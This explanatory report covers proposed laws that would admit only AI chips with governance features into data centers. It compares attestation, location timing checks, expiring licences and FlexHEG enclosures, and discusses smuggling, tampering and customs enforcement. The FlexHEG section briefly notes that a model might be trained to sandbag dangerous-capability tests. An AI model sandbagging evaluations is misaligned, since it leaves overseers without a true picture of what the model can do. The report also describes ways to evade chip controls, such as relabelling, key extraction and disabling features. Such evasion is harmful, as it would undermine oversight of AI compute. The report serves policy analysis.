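# Rules that allow only AI chips with governance features in data centers

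## What are these rules, and what gap are they meant to fill?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the chip that others are usually compared with. High-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to a figure cited in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Yet a frontier developer may use more than 100,000 H100s to train one system.

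Several researchers want AI chips to have governance features, which are functions in or attached to a chip that let outsiders check or limit its location or use. A state could order manufacturers to build in these features, and could also forbid data centers to use chips that lack them. Researchers have studied the ban on use much less than the order to manufacturers, and no state appears to have such a ban in force as of early December 2026.

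### Why regulate the chip

AI chips are physical objects, unlike training data and algorithms, which anyone with a copy can send around the world almost for free. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the standard argument for starting AI governance with hardware. Computing power is detectable because large training runs need a building and a great deal of electricity, excludable because a state can withhold advanced chips, and quantifiable because one can count the operations a chip performs.

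The supply chain is also very narrow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory accelerators need, and that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A regulator would therefore need to visit only a handful of plants to reach every new accelerator.

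This argument weakens as AI becomes more efficient. Ansari reviews evidence that a given level of capability takes less computing power each year, and that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Aarne and Petrie (2025) reply in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* that efficiency gains also help whoever has the most chips, so large operators stay at the frontier and can use their lead to build defences against weaker systems. This reply depends partly on defences keeping up. It is also less reassuring about dangers that appear at a fixed level of capability, because more people can reach that level every year.

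Hardware similar to governance features is already in common use. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, mentions the hardware that stops an iPhone from installing unauthorized applications and the hardware Google uses to check remotely that the chips in its data centers are uncompromised. For AI chips, the most discussed feature is location verification, which usually works by timing a chip's replies to servers at known locations. Its main purpose is to expose smuggling, which CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes as large enough to undermine US export controls. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

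Some proposed features go well beyond location. A chip might need a renewable licence to keep running, or it might sit in a sealed enclosure beside a second, tamper-resistant processor that checks or enforces agreed rules. Proponents call the second design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG).

### What a rule on manufacture misses

A manufacturing-side rule requires chip designers, foundries (which fabricate chips) or packagers (which join chip and memory into a finished part) to build governance features into AI chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes one such rule. Governments would require new AI chips to have tamper-resistant location tracking that is always on, and a chip would work only if it securely attested to its location.

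Such a rule takes full advantage of the narrow supply chain. But it applies when chips are made, and only in factories that the state or its partners can regulate.

Some accelerators will come from makers outside the scheme. Aarne and Petrie concede that no technical mechanism could stop a country with its own chip industry from producing accelerators without the feature. China is the obvious candidate, but assessments of its progress differ. Ansari cites one that puts Chinese chipmaking generations behind in key segments, and another that finds Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. Secret factories are a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a plant capable of making frontier accelerators would currently be too large and complex to hide, and they expect this to remain true for the coming years. However, a factory operating openly in a country outside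 the scheme could still defeat a manufacturing-side rule by exporting its chips.

Then there are chips that leave a compliant factory with the feature and lose it afterwards. The owner has the device in hand and plenty of time. Ansari sorts the likely attackers by their means:

- Companies that want to avoid licence costs would mostly go after firmware and software flaws.
- Better-funded groups in permissive countries could disturb a chip's voltage, or read its secrets from its power draw.
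- A state laboratory could edit the circuits of individual chips, though doing this to thousands of them is economically implausible. The more serious danger from states is a backdoor inserted at the design, foundry or packaging stage, which would spread through a whole production run.

The H100's existing security functions are not enough to fill this gap, because Nvidia designed them for clouds that many customers share and they do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack.

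A chip may also lack the feature because its design never included it. Gaming cards are a difficult case because, according to Aarne and Petrie, Nvidia's best ones are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its leading data-center products. Aarne and Petrie would probably still exempt gaming cards. They argue that too few exist to supply a large stockpile, and that an attempt to build one would become more obvious as the buyer's share of the supply grew.

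At the start, the largest group is the accelerators that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten use counts by the research group Epoch AI to put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A rule that covers only new production leaves them all unchanged. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owning company and attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown holders. Fewer of their locations are known. The data centers that Epoch AI has identified house only 15% of the total, though it searched only for large sites.

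New chips would also be slow to displace the old ones. Ansari reports an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop full on-chip metering of computation, and that sufficiently wide deployment would take another 4 years. That is five and a half to eight years in total. For much of that time, legacy chips (accelerators made or installed without governance features before a rule took effect) would do a large part of the world's AI computing.

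Firmware could narrow this gap somewhat. H100s already contain secure hardware that could support location checks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) estimates that firmware updates could add a form of chip licensing to existing accelerators after less than a year of research, though it would not resist tampering well.

### The rule on use and its three forms

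A deployment-side rule prohibits anyone from importing, installing or renting out an accelerator unless it is a feature-bearing chip, meaning one with the required governance features in working order. The duty falls on the importer or the operator (the company that runs a data center or controls the chips in it) instead of the manufacturer. An operator would be responsible for a chip regardless of who made it, and even if someone had disabled its features. The state could also make operators responsible for chips that went into service years ago.

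A state could apply the rule in three ways. It could ban imports of AI chips that lack the governance features, and customs officers would turn them away at the border. It could license cloud providers to rent out computing power only if they use chips with these features. Or it could require these chips in any data center it permits to be built or run.

Border checks miss chips that are made domestically or are already in the country, and cloud licences do not cover a company that keeps all its accelerators for its own use. Permits could cover both cases, but only at sites the regulator knows about. The regulator cannot enforce them at an undeclared facility, whose operator has not disclosed that it exists or holds covered chips, until someone finds it.

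### Which chips would count

Either kind of rule needs a line between accelerators and all the other processors in the world. US export controls draw theirs partly with total processing performance (TPP), which Koopmanschap and Barten mention among the metrics a threshold could use. The formula is short:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes, and a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). Multiplying by bit length keeps TPP roughly the same when the precision changes. In 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 performs about half as many operations per second, but each counts twice as much.

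TPP measures a chip's speed, while proposals to limit the training of AI models usually count total operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. At full theoretical 8-bit speed, a single H100 would need about 16 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and ten thousand would need about 14 hours. Real training is slower, but the time still depends heavily on the number of chips, so a regulator would care how many accelerators sit together as well as how fast each one is.

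There is some evidence that a technical definition of which chips are covered can work. Aarne and Petrie note that widespread illegal smuggling replaced legal circumvention after the US revised its controls in October 2023. They read this as a sign that the definition finally covered the right chips. The shift also suggests that buyers turn to smuggling when the definition is tight but checks after the sale are weak.

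### Where the idea comes from

An appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes an early version of something close to a deployment-side rule. It imagines a treaty that obliges each state to ensure that the cutting-edge AI chips in its territory "continually" have certain design features, including a unique identifier. States would also report where the chips are and keep those of data-center quality in a short list of places, such as production plants, data centers and storage sites. Because the obligation lasts as long as a chip is in the country, it covers later tampering as well as bad manufacture. However, it binds states and leaves open what each would require of its operators. Baker calls the scheme "not a policy suggestion"; it is meant to show that methods from nuclear inspection could verify such an agreement.

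Aarne and Petrie give the fullest account of how such rules would be administered. They envision an international body that would standardize a FlexHEG design, oversee its production, and keep a registry of chip fabrication plants, relevant chips and relevant data centers. The registry is meant to record AI-relevant chips that lack FlexHEG and to prevent anyone from illegally stockpiling them in unregistered data centers. Random on-site inspections would back up the registry.

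| Entry in the registry | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|
| FlexHEG device | The registered owner still controls it, and it shows no signs of tampering |
| AI-relevant chip without FlexHEG | The registered owner still controls it, and it is not part of a powerful unregistered cluster |
| Data center | The site holds no unregistered AI-relevant clusters |
| Chip fabrication plant | The production lines are not making unregistered AI-relevant chips |
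| Chipmaking equipment | The machine is at the registered plant, on the registered production line |

The first step would be a census of existing chips, drawn from chipmakers' records and any government registries. Aarne and Petrie expect high coverage, because a fairly small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of these chips in a limited number of large data centers and already keep records for export control. They admit that it would be very hard to prove that a government has no secret data centers, since it may be able to make companies falsify their records. Owners could send some of the listed chips back for retrofitting. Aarne and Petrie suggest that restricting the remaining chips, which would lack FlexHEG, to well-regulated data centers could make them harder for malicious actors to obtain.

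This is milder than a strict deployment-side rule, because an accelerator without the feature stays lawful if it is registered and in an acceptable place. Aarne and Petrie raise the possibility of banning some clusters of such chips altogether, but don't specify which ones. A state that wanted a stricter rule would need much the same registry, since it would struggle to enforce a ban on operators it could not identify.

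Other proposals contain parts of the rule. Al Ramiah and colleagues would restrict large-scale or high-risk training to chips with "model locking", a feature that keeps a trained model encrypted until an oversight body releases the key. A data center could still install other chips for other work. They would also have customs agencies seize undeclared accelerators and let states cut non-compliant companies off from cloud services or even electricity, but these penalties are for breaching registration or reporting duties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would track their own advanced chips and restrict exports to states that do not comply with international safeguards. Those restrictions depend on who receives a chip. Scher and colleagues would gather accelerators into monitored facilities,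 regardless of the chips' features.

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals for international agreements. They found on-chip verification in four proposals and a policy of consolidating chips into monitored facilities in one. They have no category for a ban on using chips that lack governance features.

### Is it law anywhere?

No such rule appears to be in force. The nearest candidate in the United States is the Chip Security Act, which is still a bill and concerns exports. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. That clause would not apply to an American data center that buys its accelerators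 at home. Even abroad, the mechanism would not have to be in the chip, because the Secretary could choose periodic audits at the buyer's site.

Industry has resisted the bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", but that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement them. In November the bill was one of three chip-security measures being considered for the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cleared three chip-export bills on December 3 to join that package, but Congress had yet to pass it.

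The United States already has a rule that applies to data centers. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, issued it in November to govern remote access to advanced chips (BIS, 2026). Its licence requirements depend on the customer and the country (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

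## What features could a rule demand, and how can an operator prove a chip has them?

A deployment-side rule would depend on the chip, unlike the US rule on remote access. Its drafters would therefore have to name the features they want and decide how an operator must prove that a chip has them.

The main features a rule could demand are attestation, location verification, operating licences that expire, and FlexHEG-style checks on workloads. Ansari rated all of them in April 2026 in a taxonomy of 20 hardware mechanisms. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no basic research, while one that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype. Where the literature was divided, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

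| Feature | What it would show a regulator | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip is genuine and runs approved firmware | Near-term on existing security hardware; requires R&D to resist a state that has the chip in its hands |
| Location verification | The chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Near-term in software; requires R&D as tamper-resistant hardware |
| Expiring operating licence | The regulator has recently allowed the chip to run | Requires R&D |
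| FlexHEG-style workload check | The chip's work kept to an agreed rule | Requires R&D |

### Attestation

An attestation is a statement signed with a secret key held in the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the statement came from that chip and that nobody has changed it. The H100 has the necessary parts, according to Ansari. Nvidia fuses keys into it at manufacture, and the chip checks its firmware's signature at startup.

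Nvidia describes how the process works in Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring large numbers of chips:

1. A small program on the server (an agent) collects measurements of the chip's firmware and settings while the chip is running.
2. The chip signs the measurements with a key that Nvidia has certified.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service.
4. The service compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

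Passing the check shows only that a genuine chip had approved, unaltered firmware at that moment, not where the chip is, who is using it or what it is computing. The chip's state could also change the next day, so a regulator would want operators to repeat the check often. Each time, the regulator would send a new random number for the chip to include in its signed reply, so that an operator could not reuse an old reply.

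Governments may not want to rely on Nvidia's verdict. Intel's *GPU attestation*, a guide to a rival verification service, describes a way to make the comparison without calling Nvidia's service, but this method still gets the reference values and the status of each certificate from Nvidia. A regulator with its own verifier would also need the manufacturer to tell it what correct firmware looks like. The rule could make disclosure of these values a condition of approval, which would exclude a foreign chipmaker's chips from the state's data centers if it refused.

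All of this depends on the key staying secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract it. They propose identifying chips by hardware fingerprints instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. A rule would need the method to work on millions of chips and keep working as they age, which small tests cannot show.

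Cryptographic methods built into a chip can also become unsafe, and Ansari points out that the owner then has to replace the hardware. Ansari considers the gap between commercial attestation and attestation fit for governance substantial but narrowing.

### Location verification

Attestation becomes a location check when someone times it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method. A "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal, the chip replies with its authenticated identity, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

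maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip's reply reaches the server 4 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the signal has travelled at most 800 km there and back, so the chip is within 400 km of the server. For a server in Singapore, this result would rule out mainland China but could not distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. Radio signals travel faster through air, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a regulator that wanted a limit valid for any kind of connection would use 600 km.

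Real connections take longer than the formula assumes, because cables follow indirect routes and the equipment along the way adds delay. This delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer, so an honest operator with a slow connection may fail the test. Using several servers narrows down where the chip could be, since it must be within range of all of them.

Every extra tenth of a millisecond in the round trip adds 10 km to the maximum possible distance between the chip and the server. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports a CSET estimate that timing checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. With a single server, that accuracy would require a round trip of about a third of a millisecond. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles.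 Either is enough to detect that a chip has moved to another continent. A deployment-side rule could need greater accuracy, because a regulator may want to know that a chip is in a particular building, and a circle with a 20-mile radius can include every data center in a city.

The method looks cheap. Ansari cites an estimate that software-based checks would need several dozen landmark servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research that found good accuracy worldwide with fewer than 500 such servers.

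CSET researchers compared timing checks with alternatives including GPS, video inspections and inventory software, as one of them, Jacob Feldgoise, describes in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and concluded that only timing checks and physical inspections were all four. In simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did, although Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement. The comparison concerns smuggling across borders, so it does not settle which method is better for checking that a domestic operator keeps its chips at a permitted site.

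Verifying a chip's location also leaves its user and use unknown. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the US think tank IAPS, treats verifying location, user and use as separate tasks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore. An American firm might be using it to serve cloud customers in the region, or a middleman linked to China might be using it, along with many others, to train a model. The signal timing used to locate the chip would be the same in both cases.

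Timing checks locate the signing key, so, like attestation, they are only as reliable as the chip's protection of that key. Ansari still considers them harder to fool than GPS, and Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has already developed software, called Fleet Intelligence, that could indicate which country a chip is in. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had demonstrated it privately. Customers could choose whether to install it. By May 2026 it was generally available, free of charge.

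The agent mostly collects maintenance data: power use, temperature, utilization, memory bandwidth, the health of the links between chips, hardware errors, and driver and firmware versions. It streams this data to Nvidia's cloud, where operators can view their chips worldwide or by "compute zone", a group of servers enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. The attestation check runs daily or on demand.

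Fleet Intelligence supports three generations of Nvidia data-center chips: Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Its attestation feature works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. An operator can therefore use the software to monitor an H100's temperature but not to prove that the chip's firmware is intact, even though the H100 has hardware for attestation.

Voltgrid News mentions the 20-mile figure in its report on Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, but the figure describes timing checks in general. Nobody appears to have published a measured accuracy for Fleet Intelligence itself. Nvidia's technical description explains the attestation steps in detail but does not mention timing replies to landmark servers.

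On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it "will require" Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out accelerators) outside the United States. The stated purpose is to let customers verify their chips' identity and location during BIS audits. Nvidia added that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. That is roughly 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips.

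The announcement gives no start date, no list of chip models and no penalty for operators that refuse. The requirement is a supplier's condition, not a law, and it does not cover American clouds or foreign companies that keep their accelerators for their own use. In one respect, though, it is closer to a deployment-side rule than the Chip Security Act is, because the duty falls on the company that runs the chips.

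Some sellers seem willing to accept Fleet Intelligence. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) spoke to Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with customers in Malaysia. Rudometkin called the new US rules "another hurdle" and worried that they could slow business with properly vetted customers, but said the company would gladly adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for chips.

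According to Nvidia's *User Interface Guide*, the dashboard shows hosts whose chips the operator has enrolled by installing the agent, so a regulator could not use even a perfect record to verify any other chips in the building. To find out whether chips were missing, the regulator would need to compare the dashboard with a separate list, such as the manufacturer's sales records.

### Operating licences that expire

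Under an operating licence, a chip would run only while it held a valid digital permit from a regulator, who would have to renew it regularly. This would enforce the rule automatically, whereas attestation and timing only produce evidence that someone then has to act on.

Ansari describes a detailed design by James Petrie, a hardware-governance researcher, in which thousands of small security blocks are spread across a chip. Each block controls a piece of circuitry that the chip needs, and has a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. To renew the allowance, the block generates a random number, the regulator signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its hardware. If the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its circuitry and the chip stops working properly.

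The blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects the blocks would need more than this once designers add protection against attackers who measure the chip's power draw or disturb its voltage.

In a milder version, a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1% of its normal performance. Ansari compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product through which Intel controls access to features already in its processors.

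A licence would prove that the regulator had recently approved the chip. It would not by itself show where the chip was or what it was doing, although the regulator could refuse to renew it unless the chip also passed a location check. The main advantage is that a missing chip would stop working even if the regulator never found it. If a licence lasted 90 days, a stolen chip would work for at most another 90 days. Shorter licences would reduce this period but make every data center more dependent on the regulator's servers and staff. A failure at the licensing office could stop everyone's computing, including that of hospitals and banks.

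Ansari's taxonomy puts licences and attestation in the same entry, which it rates as partly near-term because attestation hardware already exists. The parts that would shut a chip down require R&D. Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative because states that import chips would be reluctant to let another government disable them. Some proposals would require several governments to agree before a chip could be disabled, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

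### FlexHEG-style checks on workloads

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that could let a regulator learn what a chip has computed, which none of the features so far would do. Its FlexHEG enclosure would contain a second processor, called the guarantee processor, placed between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could read all data entering or leaving the chip.

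A regulator might want to know whether a training run stayed below a limit on operations. The guarantee processor in each device would count the operations its chip performed. The devices would exchange signed records and combine them into a single statement, for example that the developer trained this model with fewer than a given number of operations. The regulator would receive the statement without seeing the model, the training data or even the exact count. If someone tried to open a device's enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the device's keys so the device could no longer sign anything. The designers could also have this circuit disable the chip permanently.

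The same hardware could enforce rules as well as check them, for instance by stopping a training run that broke a limit. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the guarantee processor in a FlexHEG device could block the chip unless the owner installed firmware updates regularly, perhaps every three months, which would work much like an expiring licence.

FlexHEG could prove more than any other feature here, including that nobody had trained a model above a certain size on a particular set of devices. But it could not prove this about devices outside the set. It also could not reliably show that a model is safe. The guarantee processor could confirm that a model got a certain score on a safety test, but a developer might have trained the model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues think it would be very difficult to rule this out without exposing private information.

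They are confident that some version is technically feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and support only simpler rules. High physical security could take several years to develop. Ansari adds that published research has not yet addressed how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic went through a second processor. A law passed today could encourage this research or set a future date for compliance, but an operator could not yet buy a compliant chip.

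### Would the features create new dangers?

Nvidia has objected to mandatory features with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The worry is that any channel that lets a government inspect or stop a chip is also a target for criminals and hostile states. A flaw in a mandatory feature would affect every data center.

The Center for AI Safety replies that a timing check is not a backdoor, because a backdoor gives someone hidden, undocumented access to a system. A timing check measures how long a reply takes, and a software update could add it without changing the hardware. The group also argues that the Chip Security Act forbids kill switches, but this overstates the text it quotes. That text only bars anyone from construing the bill as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", so a company could still choose to add one.

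The reply is stronger for some features than others. It is strong for attestation and timing, which do not need the power to change what the chip does. Nvidia describes the Fleet Intelligence agent as read-only and has published its source code so that customers can see what information it collects. The agent still carries some risk because it is extra software with a network connection, and its utilization records could be commercially sensitive. Security hardware also has flaws. Ansari recalls that researchers repeatedly found weaknesses in SGX, Intel's system for protecting programs from the rest of the computer.

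The reply does not work for expiring licences because they are meant to stop the chip. A government that demanded them would have to defend a kill switch openly. It could limit the damage by slowing chips instead of stopping them, or by requiring more than one authority to agree. FlexHEG is a mixed case. Its designers separated the circuit that responds to tampering from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger the circuit remotely, but mandatory updates would still let whoever issues them stop chips by withholding updates.

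### Could the industry build them?

Representative Bill Foster says that Nvidia privately contradicted the Semiconductor Industry Association's doubts about chip tracking. His account is weaker as evidence because he also said that Nvidia's representatives never put this in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026).

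Public statements and actions by engineers and Nvidia are better evidence. Petrie, who once worked on firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that the update for timing checks would not be much work for Nvidia. According to the same article, Nvidia has acknowledged that it could build a system to send limited information about location and configuration. It now plans to require a whole class of customers to use a tool for this purpose. After November 30, it is hard to argue that reporting a chip's identity and approximate location is infeasible, at least for recent Nvidia chips whose operators cooperate.

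Tech Policy Press argues that even if each chip can report its position, turning millions of reports into useful conclusions would require extensive infrastructure, reliable cooperation between countries and intensive checking. Fleet Intelligence does not show that this is feasible at that scale, because 100,000 chips are a small part of the total and Nvidia has not published how often the checks fail or who investigates failures. A deployment-side rule would ease part of the problem, because the regulator would know which operator had to explain a missing report.

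The features also don't have to be perfect to be worthwhile. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that location verification has downsides, but that the chips are so valuable that some sacrifices are probably justified even if people can get around the controls. Tavenner quotes an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise expects location checks to make this smuggling more expensive and so deter some of it, but thinks it is impossible to know exactly how much.

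This evidence supports requiring attestation and approximate location, but not hardware-based expiring licences or FlexHEG, for which nobody has a working prototype.

### How a law could define a compliant chip

A law needs a test that an operator can apply before buying a chip and that a court can apply afterwards. The simplest test is whether the chip's model is on an approved list. The regulator examines a design and, if it approves, lets operators install any chip of that model. This costs little and suits qualities that nobody can check remotely, such as the strength of a FlexHEG enclosure. However, it depends on each chip being the model named on its label.

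A certificate for each chip would deal with false labels. The manufacturer or a testing body would record the chip's identity and public key and certify that its features worked. An inspector could later send the chip a random number and use the recorded key to check the signed reply. The regulator could cancel the certificates of missing chips.

Neither a model list nor a unit certificate would reveal that an operator had switched a feature off. Suppose two operators have identical Blackwell chips that passed every factory test, and only one operator installs the Fleet Intelligence agent. Both chips have valid certificates, but only the one with the agent reports anything. If the law required only the right model or a valid certificate, an operator could fill a data center with approved chips, leave the features off and still comply.

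Under continuous proof, a chip would count as having the required features only while its operator could show that it had recently passed checks. The law would have to specify how recent the checks must be, which measurements the chip must sign, and who verifies them. It would also need to allow for ordinary faults. If an operator had 100,000 chips and 99.9% of them passed each day, 100 would fail daily. The law might therefore give the operator a few days to repair a chip, remove it or explain the problem before treating the failure as an offence. A longer grace period would mean fewer false accusations, but it would also let an operator run a chip with a disabled feature for longer without penalty.

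The three tests work best together. Model approval would cover the design, the unit certificate would connect a key to a particular chip, and continuous proof would show that the feature was still on. Some sites may have no outside connection, so they could not send daily reports. An inspector could test their chips in person, but Ansari notes that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot monitor chips continuously.

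Drafters would also have to choose between requiring a particular technology and requiring a result. CSET recommends that BIS initially accept any location method that meets CSET's four criteria. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises the Chip Security Act for letting companies choose their method, including physical checks. This flexibility would help a law keep up with new technology and let rival chipmakers qualify with different designs. But a deployment-side rule would also have to require that the chip itself produce the proof, because physical inspection meets all of those criteria and can confirm the location of a chip that has no governance features.

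## How would an import ban work?

Once a law defines which chips have the required governance features, a country could first enforce the rule at its border. Most countries import nearly all their AI chips, and customs officers can already stop goods and demand documents. They would probably check chips much as they check other regulated goods.

### From the port to the data center

Suppose a cloud company orders 100 servers, each holding eight accelerators, in a participating state (one that has adopted the deployment-side rule).

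1. Before the servers arrive, the importer files a declaration giving their value, origin and tariff code. The ban would add a question about covered accelerators and require a list of all 800 serial numbers.
2. The importer attaches a certificate of conformity, in which the manufacturer or a testing body confirms that this model of chip has the required features.
3. Customs software compares the serial numbers with the maker's register. A match should mean that the chip is an approved model, that it left the factory with its features working, and that nobody has reported it stolen or already declared it elsewhere.
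4. Officers open some of the shipments, compare the labels with the list, and perhaps ask a few chips for a signed attestation.
5. Customs releases the servers, holds them until the importer fixes a problem, or seizes them.

Inspecting a sample of imported servers looks manageable. A state that imported a million accelerators a year in eight-chip servers would receive 125,000 servers. To open 1% of them, inspectors would have to open about five each working day.

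Paper checks alone would be easy to cheat. A smuggler could copy the serial number of a compliant chip onto one without the features, and officials checking the register would notice only if both chips turned up. An attestation is much harder to fake because the chip signs it with a secret key, which can't be copied from the label. However, the chip has to be running to sign anything. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, and few customs warehouses could power many of them at once.

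Customs could instead release the servers on a bond and require the chips to attest at the data center within a few days. The United States similarly lets importers bring in certain vehicles that do not meet federal safety standards if they post a bond worth 150% of the vehicle's value. They then have 120 days to bring the vehicle up to standard. On those terms, a $300,000 server would need a $450,000 bond. This approach would work well for accelerators that need only a firmware update but poorly for those that need new hardware.

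The regulator would also need technical staff who could answer customs quickly. Under EU product law, customs officers who suspect a product breaks the rules suspend its release and notify the responsible authority. They generally have to release the product unless the authority asks them within four working days to keep holding it.

### What the border check would miss

Customs systems sort goods by tariff codes that were not designed for AI accelerators. The same chip can arrive under different codes, depending on whether it is imported alone or inside a larger product, such as a server.

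| How the accelerator arrives | Usual international code | What else has this code |
|---|---|---|
| Bare processor | 8542.31 | Ordinary processors and controllers |
| Board or module | 8473.30 | Many other computer parts |
| Complete server | 8471.50 | Servers with no accelerator |

Almost all trading countries use these six digits, and the World Customs Organization revises them only about every five years. A state can act sooner by adding its own digits or a technical test. The United States used a technical test in January 2026, when it put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips that included Nvidia's H200. It defined the group by tariff codes and by ranges for TPP and memory bandwidth. TPP alone could not distinguish the H200 from the H100, which has the same TPP but slower memory.

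Customs could also ask importers for a product's export-control classification, which American exporters already have to work out. The US list has one entry for advanced chips (3A090) and another for computers that contain them (4A090). With either method, honest importers would know what they have to do, but an officer inspecting a closed server would still have to trust the declaration or open the case.

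Shipping through third countries would be a smaller problem for an import ban than for export controls, because the ban would depend on the chip's features and not its origin. A Taiwanese accelerator in a server assembled in Mexico would face the same test as one flown in directly. But the detour would give a dishonest seller a chance to change labels and papers. In a customs union such as the EU, goods that clear one port can move freely between members, so sellers could bring banned chips in through the port with the weakest checks. The law would also have to cover free-trade zones, where goods can be stored, and sometimes used, without formally entering the customs territory.

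An import ban would not cover domestically made chips. This gap would be almost nothing in Britain, which makes no leading accelerators, but large in China. It is growing in the United States, where TSMC began producing Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in 2025. At first, TSMC had to send the chips to Taiwan for packaging, so they came back as imports. Chips that are also packaged in the United States would fall outside the ban.

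Customs also checks a chip only once, so an operator could turn the features off afterward. Or it could avoid the ban by renting chips abroad that lack the features.

### What smuggling reveals about border checks

Estimates of AI chip smuggling into China vary widely. CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Tavenner quotes a later estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined. That averages more than 225,000 a year, which is well above CNAS's median but within its range. The two-year total is only about 2% of the world's stock of frontier AI chips, but it would be enough for several very large training clusters.

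Smuggling methods are better documented than the total number of chips smuggled. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that smugglers usually import chips legally into a third country, then relabel them and send them on to China, as in the Malaysian case that CNAS recounts. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The same article cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

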